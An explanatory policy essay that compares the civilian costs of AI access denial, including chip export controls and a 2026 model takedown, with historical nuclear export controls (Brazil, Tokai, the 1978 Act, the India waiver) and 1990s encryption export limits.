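# The civilian cost of denying access to general-purpose AI, compared with nuclear controls

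## The claim, and how to count the cost of denial

A denial regime is a set of rules under which suppliers withhold a technology from some states, firms or people. The standard example is nuclear trade, in which exporting states sell reactors and fuel to countries that want electricity, but try to keep bomb material, and the plants that make it, from countries that might want weapons. The United States has taken a comparable approach to artificial intelligence since October 2022, restricting exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI models. In June 2026 an order took offline two AI models made by the American company Anthropic.

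Nuclear power is a narrow industry, whereas businesses, scientists and a large public use AI models as working tools. Denying access to those models therefore affects many people who pose no danger. A number of scholars conclude from this difference that nuclear-style denial is the wrong model for AI, and a stronger version of the argument is that governments could not sustain it. Whether that is right depends on what particular restrictions have cost and on what counts as a cost.

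### Dual-use and general-purpose technology

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) compares today's controls on China with those of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1949 to 1994 without a treaty. Its members, including the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. The lists included computers, software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment, all of which are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications.

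*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), points out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so a government cannot judge from that label alone how much civilians would lose from a denial. CoCom's members meant to leave ordinary trade alone but found this hard to do. In the Bucy Report of 1976, advisers to the US Defense Department argued that even commercial computers merited control, because their widespread use improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. They treated broad civilian use as a reason to deny more. Lind and Mastanduno expect any regime that starts out selective to expand in the same way, and they find that the controls on China already have.

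A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, is one that most of the economy uses and that makes further inventions possible. The term comes from *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995), which gives three properties of such a technology: many downstream sectors use it as an input, it has inherent room for technical improvement, and it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that as it improves, research and development in the sectors that use it becomes more productive. This last property makes the cost of denial hard to measure. If a laboratory loses access to a tool, somebody could in principle estimate the work it loses that month, but nobody can observe what it would have invented with the tool later.

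### The claim and its authors

The American security scholars Horowitz and Kahn (2025) state the claim most fully in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They give three reasons why the nuclear model does not apply to AI.

The most familiar reason is scope. Nuclear technology has few important uses, and the bomb matters most politically, while AI has applications across sectors. Their next reason is that AI lacks excludable inputs, meaning inputs that their owners can keep from others. Nobody can produce a nuclear chain reaction without plutonium or enriched uranium, and neither is widely available. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Horowitz and Kahn grant that a handful of firms dominate the supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC depends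 on, and the American company Nvidia leads in design. They consider this control temporary and already imperfect, given reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

The remaining reason is that AI's strategic value rises by degrees with performance, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or lacks one, and even an old, crude weapon transforms its position. A successful nuclear control therefore shuts a rival out, while a control on AI can at most preserve a gap between what the supplier has and what the rival can get. Horowitz and Kahn accordingly describe export controls as a window of time before competitors catch up. They make an exception for a breakthrough to superintelligence, which might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI all-or-nothing too, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. A reader who thinks such a breakthrough likely will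 give this third reason much less weight.

Similar arguments had appeared earlier. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) noted that developers increasingly design AI for mass use and called it "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" in that respect. They added that inspectors can detect bomb materials by the traces they leave, but software leaves no such traces. In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argued that no narrow capability or "mode" separates peaceful from harmful AI, since a system that helps scientists synthesise drug compounds could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. They conceded more on chips than Horowitz and Kahn later did. They accepted that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, because a finite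 number of countries produce the necessary hardware, even if governments can do little once a developer has released a model openly.

These writers argue mainly about feasibility. They hold that AI will spread whatever governments do, and none of them quantifies what civilians would lose if governments tried hard to stop it. The claim that breadth of benefit makes denial unsustainable goes further, since it means that even a workable control would impose losses that firms, allies and voters would not accept for long. The two arguments are connected because a leaky control provides less security for the same civilian loss. But an effective control could still cause too much civilian loss, and a control that causes little could be ineffective.

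The claim also has critics among scholars who study the comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that AI's general-purpose character is a common objection to the comparison, and replies that two technologies need not be alike for a comparison to be useful, since it can supply concepts, warn of what will fail, and make ambitious proposals discussable. This defends the analogy as a research method more than it defends denial as a policy. Her review also includes a more direct reply from researchers who study the governance of computing power. They argue that a state can control chips even where it cannot control software, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. They acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not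 radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no close nuclear parallel.

### Why a widely used technology is hard to police

Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains the difficulty more precisely than the term "dual-use" does. It sorts technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how much military and civilian development overlap, how the technology is deployed, and how fast an owner could convert one use into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. For this dimension, they borrow the ideas of pervasiveness and low marginal cost from the economics of general-purpose technologies.

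Each dimension creates its own problem for an arms control agreement. If military and civilian uses look alike, the parties need close inspection to catch cheating. If the technology is highly integrated, inspectors see far more than the agreement covers, including unrelated weapons and trade secrets. When a technology has both properties, an agreement is credible only with intrusive inspection, which states cannot tolerate. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed position on the two dimensions over time, and the outcomes mostly fit.

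| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Niche technology** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with a mix of verification measures | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Widely used technology** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970: no agreements |

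The nuclear entry shows why integration matters. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology. States could accept inspections because a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or car factories. Space technology became harder to control as integration rose. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no verification provisions because American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. By the late 1970s, both commercial and military users had come to depend on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

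Space launchers and missiles, by contrast, became easier to tell apart. A proposed missile freeze failed in the mid-1960s, when both used the same boosters and similar launch pads. Once the superpowers began to put missiles in hardened silos, the difference was easy to see, and agreements followed. How easily civilian and military uses can be distinguished therefore depends partly on how a technology is designed and deployed. Hatz reports that a 2024 paper by Hickey proposes a similar approach for AI, arguing that making permitted and restricted systems technically easier to distinguish is crucial for any future verification.

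Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings because the signs of its purpose are hidden in its code, and that owners will refuse this access because so many other products and weapons use the same methods. This is a forecast. AI is not among the technologies they coded, and they excluded mere components, such as microprocessors. Their mechanism also concerns agreements in which rivals limit themselves and accept inspection, whereas a supplier can refuse to sell without inspecting anything.

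The theory also matters for denial because a supplier that wants to keep selling to civilians must be able to tell them from military buyers. If it can't, it must either refuse both or accept that some of what it sells will reach the military. In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) finds this pattern in American policy. From the 1990s Washington approved dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. As China's state, firms and armed forces grew more entangled, American officials lost confidence in the distinction and moved to country-wide restrictions on some advanced technologies. Distinguishability therefore depends on the buyer's political system as well as on the technology. Kot warns that he has studied only one case, but the mechanism is plausible,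 and it means that poor information about buyers directly adds to the civilian cost of denial.

The sources disagree about nuclear technology itself. Klyman and Piliero see "hard lines" between peaceful and military use, while Vaynman and Volpe consider the two hard to distinguish and cite a 1963 American intelligence estimate that found the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program." The two pairs are describing different properties. An inspector who looks at an enrichment plant cannot easily tell what its owner intends, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But a supplier can sell a country a light-water reactor and its fuel while withholding the enrichment plant, and the country still gets electricity. This is separability, the extent to which suppliers can withhold the dangerous part of a technology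 while its civilian uses continue. It matters more than distinguishability for the cost of a denial regime, and Klyman and Piliero find it missing in AI.

### Four costs

A denial can harm several parties at once, and estimates that count only one of them are misleading. Lost sales are the revenue a supplier gives up because of a control. They are the easiest cost to document, since companies report them, but revenue somewhat overstates the damage because a firm that sells less also spends less on production.

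Lost use is the value users forgo, measured against the best substitute they can still get. These users may be foreign or domestic, and their losses seldom appear in anyone's accounts.

Diplomatic cost is the goodwill, trust and cooperation that a supplier state loses by denying access, especially among allies. CoCom faced this cost repeatedly. In the best-known case, revealed in 1987, a Japanese and a Norwegian firm had sold the Soviets milling machinery that helped them make quieter submarine propellers. Lind and Mastanduno write that when Washington, frustrated by weak enforcement, applied its own controls to firms in allied countries, it set off political crises within its alliances. They expect worse crises over China, because America's partners have more trade at stake there than the United States does and feel less threatened by China.

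Induced substitution occurs when a control drives buyers to rival suppliers, which then grow. After the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei from American technology, Huawei developed its own operating system, which put it in a position to challenge Google and Apple. This cost appears late, and it also undermines the control, because no one can deny a technology to a target that has a domestic supplier.

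Lost use is the hardest of the four to estimate and the one on which the claim about AI depends most. What a user would pay for a technology is the wrong measure if something nearly as good remains available. For a withheld AI model the sum is

lost use = users × days × (daily value of the withheld model − daily value of the best substitute).

The cost of taking a model offline depends on how good the substitutes are. In an example with invented figures, a government takes a model with 10 million users offline for 18 days. If another company's model does their work almost as well, so that each user loses $2 a day by switching, the total loss is $360 million. If there is no good substitute and each user loses $20 a day, the total is $3.6 billion.

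The security benefit of a denial is likewise what a hostile user could do with the withheld model, minus what that user can do with the best alternative. A good substitute that is open to everyone therefore lowers both the cost and the benefit of denial. The obvious candidates are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were free to download. Horowitz and Kahn argue that if such models suffice for most business, illicit and military purposes, a non-proliferation regime becomes even harder. Civilians would also lose less under the regime, which weakens the argument from cost while strengthening the argument that denial is infeasible. Anyone who claims that denying AI would impose a ruinous cost and would also be futile because equivalents are everywhere needs to explain how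 both can be true of the same model at the same time.

Both can be true if the substitute serves some users better than others. A second-best model might do office work nearly as well as the withheld one but be much worse at finding flaws in software. Denial would then do little harm to ordinary users and still hinder attackers. Conversely, an attacker who needs help with one narrow task might find it in an older model, while a company that has built its products around the newest model has no comparable substitute.

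*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether $2 and $20 a day are sensible figures. It reports choice experiments that measured how much representative samples of American adults would have to be paid to give up all AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 and the median $11.40, or roughly $4.15 and 38 cents a day. As the Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains, people who give up a product also stop paying for it, so these amounts measure value beyond the price and can be added to a supplier's lost sales without counting the price twice. By this standard $2 a day is generous for a consumer who loses one model and keeps the rest, since it is about half the mean for losing every chatbot. $20 a day would fit people whose paid work depends on a particular model, and a survey of consumers probably misses most of what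 their employers would lose.

The mean is about eleven times the median, so a minority of heavy users must account for most of the total. Exempting those users would remove much of the cost of denial, if the supplier could identify and trust them.

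## Nuclear trade: a narrow industry, but not a costless denial

Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear technology has few important uses, but suppliers still repeatedly had to weigh significant civilian benefits when they refused a sale. The industry is small, and suppliers found a way to sell most of what it offers while withholding the technology that leads to a bomb. But between 1975 and 2008 they quarrelled over that technology, sometimes bitterly, and the civilian interest often won.

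### How small the industry is

The world had 413 reactors in operation and 75 under construction at the end of 2025, according to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) data in Foro Nuclear's *Nuclear power around the world*. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects it for signs of weapons work. Reactors in 31 countries supplied 9.0 per cent of the world's electricity, down from a peak of 17.5 per cent in 1996, according to WISE (2026), an information service critical of nuclear power. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's own body, gives much the same share in *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. Only around a dozen countries enrich uranium, and a handful reprocess civilian fuel on any scale.

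Some countries depend on nuclear power far more than the average, and Ukraine has drawn more than half its electricity from reactors. But a reactor produces the same electricity as a coal or gas plant, so a country that is refused one loses the difference in cost and security between nuclear power and its next best source. That difference was small when oil was cheap. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, many governments thought it was very large, and the worst disputes over nuclear exports began within two years.

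### Selling the reactor and withholding the bomb material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The light-water reactor, the most common type, needs fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs around 90 per cent. Enrichment raises the share, nowadays in fast-spinning centrifuges. The other route to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms from uranium in a reactor and stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it chemically.

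A country can run reactors for decades without enrichment or reprocessing plants if it imports low-enriched fuel and stores its spent fuel or sends it abroad. Nuclear power can therefore be separated from the plants that can also make weapons material.

The separation has limits, though, because an enrichment plant can serve either purpose. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. A plant that starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste needs about 5.3 units for each kilogram at 4 per cent and about 193 units for each kilogram at 90 per cent. Making one kilogram of bomb-grade uranium takes roughly 27 kilograms of the 4 per cent material, which account for 143 of the 193 units. The owner of a stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done about three-quarters of the work. A large reactor needs some 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, or about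 105,000 units. If the owner rearranged the centrifuges, the same capacity could make more than 500 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year, enough for about twenty weapons at 25 kilograms each.

Plutonium raises a similar problem. A cable described in The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013) records an American arms control official telling a Japanese diplomat in February 1977 that plutonium from ordinary power reactors could be used in weapons, though many people in the industry believed it could not. So the separation works only while a country has neither plant, and suppliers have to refuse the plants themselves, whatever the buyer's stated purpose.

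Reprocessing plutonium had a civilian rationale in the 1970s, when Japan, France and West Germany all planned to use plutonium in breeder reactors. These reactors produce more fuel than they burn, so they were expected to free a country from imported uranium. The plans mostly failed, but governments believed in them and fought for them, so Klyman and Piliero overstate the case when they describe reprocessing as a step that has "no peaceful purpose". A country without its own fuel plants also depends on foreigners for fuel, even if it never runs short of electricity, and for many buyers this dependence was the main harm of denial.

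### From secrecy to a bargain

The United States began with almost total denial. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped officials from sharing nuclear information even with Britain and Canada, which had helped build the first bombs. The secrecy did not hold other countries back for long. In 1949, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by 1950 at the earliest, but it tested one within months of their report, as the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud recalls in the magazine Asterisk. Britain followed in 1952.

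In his December 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed a different approach, in which countries would accept international oversight and limits on weapons work in return for peaceful nuclear technology and training. An essay that Hatz co-wrote describes it as both a grand bargain and a Cold War strategy, since it also served to reinforce American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence. The civilian benefits gave buyers a reason to accept the limits, so a supplier that cut those benefits also weakened that reason.

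The offer had exclusions from the start. In 1954 Brazil's National Research Council secretly sent chemists to occupied West Germany to learn about centrifuges, then tried to buy some from a German firm. The occupation authorities refused to allow the sale. According to the historian William Burr, who published the documents in the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Vault*, an American policy of denying centrifuges to every country that sought them dates from this period.

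The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the bargain into law. Its members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting checks on nuclear material). In return, Article IV promised them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. According to *Roots of Animosity* (Hilfrich, 2014), this guarantee of civilian use and exports was the main reason West Germany agreed to sign. Part of the West German nuclear industry had lobbied for the treaty. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) reports that a trade magazine warned in 1969 that delay would harm German competitiveness more than signing would.

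Article IV does not list the technologies that members may have, and many governments read it as covering enrichment and reprocessing. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device developed with the help of a civilian programme supplied mainly by Canada and the United States. Suppliers responded with a "trigger list" of items that they would export only under safeguards, and the main exporters began to meet privately in London. This London Club became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow voluntary guidelines on sensitive exports. The treaty promised the fullest exchange of nuclear technology, but exporters now decided as a group how much developing countries would get.

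Robichaud notes that only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa acquired nuclear weapons after 1974, though the CIA had named ten potential candidates. The regime held in that important sense, but he gives much of the credit to alliances, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against the bomb, so the record is weak evidence for export denial on its own. He also cites the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012), whose subtitle is *How "Atoms for Peace" Programs Cause Nuclear Insecurity*. If that is right, sharing civilian nuclear technology harmed security in a way that a stricter policy would have avoided.

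### Brazil's German reactors

Brazil first approached the American company Westinghouse for reactors and the plants to fuel them. The US government would not let Westinghouse supply a full fuel cycle, so Brazil turned to West Germany. On 27 June 1975, West Germany agreed to supply eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Bandarra values the deal at about 12 billion marks and calls it the largest single export in German history.

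American officials had tried to split the package two months earlier. At a meeting in Bonn, they asked the Germans to delay the enrichment and reprocessing exports but not the reactors. The Germans answered that Brazil would not buy the reactors without the rest, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*. The Americans feared this kind of commercial pressure on exporters to offer sensitive technology as a "sweetener" for reactor sales. So even when technologies are technically separable, it may be hard to sell one without the other. A buyer with several suppliers to choose from can insist on the whole package unless the suppliers agree not to sell it.

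West Germany had a lot to lose, because its nuclear industry did only 40 per cent of its business at home, and a growing protest movement was shrinking that market. In March 1977 Chancellor Helmut Schmidt gave the American secretary of state figures on the German jobs at risk. German diplomats also cited Article IV, although Brazil had not joined the treaty, and pointed out that the deal put Brazil's nuclear industry under meaningful IAEA controls for the first time. Foreign Minister Genscher called the American policy "technological colonialism". The Americans replied that the safeguards covered only what West Germany supplied, so Brazil could copy the technology in other plants. Germany's own disarmament specialist, Ambassador Roth, had made similar objections before the signing, but his superiors set them aside.

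President Ford's government did not press the point. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned in 1976 that if allied suppliers would not follow voluntarily, Washington would have to coerce them or jeopardise its own policy. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, a study of his dealings with Brazil, reports that he also wanted to accommodate Brazil, partly because American companies were interested in its market. The study finds that Brazil would probably have accepted his terms if Ford had stayed in office.

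Jimmy Carter, who succeeded Ford in January 1977, was less cautious. His officials offered Brazil guaranteed supplies of enriched uranium so that it would not need its own plants. This would have given Brazil the electricity without the bomb material, but its foreign minister rejected the offer as unreliable and as a "permanent position of dependence". He had some grounds for this, because the United States had recently delayed deliveries to both Brazil and Europe. The Wilson Center's *Brazil's 1975 Nuclear Agreement with West Germany* explains that doubts about American fuel supplies had helped to persuade Brazil to look for another partner.

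Carter had to give way on the existing contract. Schmidt approved delivery of the plant blueprints and specified that they go out before Carter announced his new nuclear policy in April 1977. But in June West Germany promised to export no more reprocessing plants, and it quietly dropped a planned deal with Iran. The quarrel did lasting damage, and Hilfrich shows Schmidt still complaining about it in December 1978, in a conversation about the world economy.

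France could withhold reprocessing technology more easily than Germany could. It had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but by October 1977 it had decided to stop the sale. French officials had realised that France could earn more by reprocessing other countries' fuel at home than by helping them build plants and become competitors. The Germans had no comparable service to sell, and their industry depended on exporting equipment.

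Most of the benefit that the two sides fought over never arrived. Only one of the eight reactors, Angra-2, produced power, and it joined the grid in 2000 after 24 years of construction. Another remains unfinished and the other six never got past planning, according to DW's *Controversial German-Brazilian nuclear agreement turns 50* (2025). Hilfrich blames Brazil's finances more than American pressure. But he also writes that the lack of a full fuel cycle led Brazil to start an autonomous nuclear programme in 1978, outside the agreement and its safeguards. This induced substitution was worse for the suppliers than a rival's sale of reactors, because they could not inspect the new programme.

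The results elsewhere were just as uneven. South Korea, which depended on American troops, gave up a reprocessing plant in the mid-1970s after Washington put the alliance at stake. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* compares American efforts to stop fuel-making in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan, and concludes that optimism about the United States' ability to dissuade such countries is misplaced.

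### Carter, Japan and the Tokai plant

Carter also applied his policy at home, indefinitely deferring commercial reprocessing in the United States in April 1977. His directive on non-proliferation called on all nations to pause sensitive nuclear work. Japan was then about to open a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai-mura. Because the plant would handle fuel of American origin, an existing agreement required the United States to join in finding that safeguards could work there, which in practice gave Carter a veto.

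Japan imported three-quarters of its energy resources from Middle Eastern oil states, according to the U.S. State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda publicly called the Tokai reprocessing facility a "life and death issue". Japanese negotiators also complained of discrimination, because West Germany and other European countries faced no such demand.

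The case is unusual because officials tried to estimate what the denial would cost. In June and July 1977 a joint team of experts examined fourteen ways of running the plant and estimated that the changes could cost Japan between $240 million and $2.2 billion. *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977) set out the three most plausible choices for Carter. Two of them involved coprocessing, which yields a mixture of uranium and plutonium instead of pure plutonium.

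| What the United States would allow | Extra cost to Japan | Extra cost if Japan could easily get plutonium elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Run the plant as designed for a limited time, as a test of advanced safeguards | About $15 million | No figure |
| Start as designed with about 70 tons of fuel, then experiment with coprocessing | Up to $241–380 million | As low as $49–85 million |
| Run the plant only for coprocessing, after rebuilding it | Up to $243–400 million | As low as $57–100 million |

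With another source of plutonium, the cost of either coprocessing option falls by three-quarters or more, as the last column shows. The figures are undiscounted and include interest and debt on idle equipment, and the officials were unsure whether Japan could get the plutonium or what it would pay. Still, even $400 million was less than 0.1 per cent of Japan's national output in 1977. The money alone cannot explain why Fukuda spoke of life and death, or why the American ambassador called Tokai the most critical issue between the two countries. Japan also stood to lose a hoped-for escape from imported energy and equal standing with Europe.

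The security gain was also doubtful. Smith and colleagues admitted that few experts thought coprocessing added much protection against misuse, and that no option could fully prevent diversion to weapons. They recommended the middle course.

Carter gave way on most of it. Ambassador Mike Mansfield persuaded him that stopping the plant would harm relations with Japan, according to declassified documents cited in *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (The Japan Times, 2003). In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Tokai could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel. In turn, Japan agreed to store the plutonium for an initial two years instead of turning it into reactor fuel, and accepted that plutonium was not ready for commercial use in ordinary reactors, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Washington later extended the arrangement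 to April 1981. In 1987 the Reagan administration agreed to give Japan advance consent to reprocess, so Japan no longer had to ask each time.

In hindsight, the Americans were largely right about the civilian value of plutonium. Ryukichi Imai, a senior figure in the Japanese industry, conceded privately in 1977 that it was not yet an economic fuel. The Japanese Atomic Energy Research Institute later concluded that the country did not need its planned second plant, a conclusion that a White House official called "something of a bombshell". Burr's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (National Security Archive, 2018) reports that the Monju breeder reactor ran for only 250 days in more than twenty years before the government decided in 2016 to decommission it, and that Japan had accumulated 48 tonnes of separated plutonium with no clear use. Japan would therefore have lost little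 electricity if Carter had held firm. Relations with Japan would still have suffered, because the diplomatic harm depended on what the Japanese believed in 1977 and not on how breeder reactors turned out.

Approving Tokai also made later refusals harder to defend, an effect that an estimate for a single plant leaves out. American officials worried that approval would encourage similar demands from Brazil, Pakistan and India, and South Korea has since asked why it may not do what Japan does. An official on Carter's National Security Council used precedent to argue the other side, saying that Washington could hardly refuse Japan after tacitly accepting the German sale to Brazil.

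### The 1978 Act and the missing reactor orders

In March 1978 Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 95-242*, 1978), which set stricter conditions for American nuclear exports. Non-nuclear-weapon states that wanted American reactors and fuel had to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, and nobody could reprocess American-supplied fuel without U.S. consent. The Act required officials to renegotiate existing agreements on these terms. It also offered an incentive, since one of its stated purposes was to make the United States a reliable supplier to countries with effective non-proliferation policies.

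Foreign governments doubted that the United States was reliable as a supplier. A utility that plans to run a reactor for forty years has little use for an agreement that one side can reopen by threatening a cut-off. Schmidt called the law an "unfriendly act" and a breach of law, and Imai said that the United States could "no longer" impose its "version of truth" on the world. According to Hilfrich, Carter then applied the law leniently, which limited the damage.

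American manufacturers complained that the controls cost them sales. Their share of export orders did fall, but the fall began in 1973, so the 1978 Act cannot have caused it. US suppliers had won 85 per cent of the available export orders through 1972 but only 42 per cent over the next three years, according to *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (1977), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits the government for Congress.

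GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) examined the Act's effect on exports and the nuclear industry but could not determine it. The American share of reactor exports in the non-communist world had dropped from 86 per cent in 1970–73 to less than half in 1974–79. GAO attributed the decline to foreign manufacturers, some of which had learned from technology that American firms sold them. These manufacturers took over their home markets and then competed for exports. Demand for reactors was also weak in the United States, which made every lost order hurt American firms more and made the controls easy to blame.

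The auditors found no effect, but they could have missed one. A buyer that never asks an American firm for a bid leaves no record of a lost sale, and the stricter policy had been taking shape since 1974. The refusal to let Westinghouse offer Brazil a full fuel cycle is one clear case of a control sending a large order elsewhere. But much of the fall in market share would have happened anyway, so not all of it counts as a cost of denial.

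Foreign competition also reduced what the United States could achieve alone. According to the reference entry *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)*, members of Congress knew when they passed the Act that buyers facing strict American controls could switch to less careful suppliers. By 1980 European and Soviet plants were enriching uranium for foreign reactors, a service the United States had once monopolised. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* found that the Act had provoked considerable opposition from trading partners and industry and had so far achieved limited results. The report nevertheless described the law as an important step that could reduce the threat of proliferation if other countries adopted similar controls.

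Carter also hoped to find a fuel cycle that everyone could accept. He launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a series of technical meetings that ran from 1977 to 1980, partly to promote alternatives that would not produce weapons-usable material. If it had succeeded, the argument about lost civilian benefit would have largely disappeared, because countries could have had nuclear energy without producing such material.

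It did not succeed. The participants found no technical means of removing the proliferation risk from reprocessing, and they would not rank the fuel cycles by danger. Some did not accept the American view that using plutonium in ordinary reactors was uneconomic. The nuclear states disagreed among themselves, and developing countries wanted to be free to develop fuel cycles. The meetings did let Washington put off decisions on requests from Japan and France while they lasted. But Carter did not get the international backing he had sought, and by the summer of 1980 his envoy Gerard Smith was discussing easier terms with Japan and Western Europe.

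### The exception for India

The suppliers had organised in response to India's test, and they shut India out of most nuclear trade for decades. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group required buyers outside the treaty to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. India refused because some of its facilities made weapons material. It built its own reactors, but it had little high-grade uranium ore, and by the mid-2000s a fuel shortage was limiting their output.

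In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to end India's exclusion from nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian and military nuclear programmes and open only the civilian one to IAEA inspectors. It eventually put 14 of its 22 reactors on the civilian list. The United States sought a closer partnership with a rising power, while American, French and Russian firms hoped for orders. A single member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could have blocked the plan, because the group works by consensus.

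Austria, Ireland and New Zealand led the resistance to the waiver at the Group's meetings in Vienna in August and September 2008. They objected that it would reward a country that had tested weapons outside the treaty, and they wanted trade to stop if India tested again. India restated its voluntary moratorium on testing, the United States lobbied hard, and the objectors gave way on 6 September. None of the three ran nuclear power stations or sold reactors, so they had no commercial stake in the outcome and little to bargain with.

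This separation differed from the one suppliers had tried to impose on Brazil and Japan. India already had the bomb and the plants to make more, so withholding fuel no longer kept it from getting either. Continued denial would have done some harm to Indian electricity users while providing much less security than it had in 1974. Objectors replied that the rule mattered to more countries than India's neighbours, because other governments had given up weapons partly in exchange for trade that India would now enjoy too. Imported uranium could also free India's own supply for weapons. The Group limited the damage by writing the waiver for India alone. Pakistan sought similar treatment and did not get it.

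## Encryption in the 1990s: controls on software that commerce came to need

Nuclear suppliers tried to sell reactors while withholding the plants that make bomb material. In the 1990s the United States tried something similar with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American companies could sell weak encryption almost anywhere, but they generally needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. The two were easy to tell apart, because the strength of a well-designed cipher depends mainly on the length of its key, but the restriction became hard to maintain once ordinary software also needed strong encryption.

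### Short keys for export

For decades, the main users of encryption were governments, which used it to protect military and diplomatic messages. The United States wanted to keep reading other countries' messages, so it put encryption on its Munitions List, and exporters had to apply to the State Department as if they were selling arms. Until 1983, every export needed its own licence, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

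The government then made exceptions. By 1996 companies could export encryption of any strength if it worked only for banking or money transactions. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering were exempt too, and American firms could usually get licences for their own foreign offices. For mass-market software, a 1992 agreement with an industry association allowed keys of 40 bits. The committee looked for an analytical basis for that number, found none, and concluded it was most likely a political compromise.

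A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker with no faster method can try them all, which is called a brute-force search. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran such a search on a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. The table shows how long that machine would need for longer keys.

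| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key at 830,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 31 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁵ years |

On average an attacker finds the key after trying half the possibilities, and the student found his in eight days. A French researcher, Damien Doligez, had done the same in the summer of 1995 with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. He attacked an order form that a customer might have sent to the browser company Netscape in "secure" mode. He pointed out that many people had access to that much computing power.

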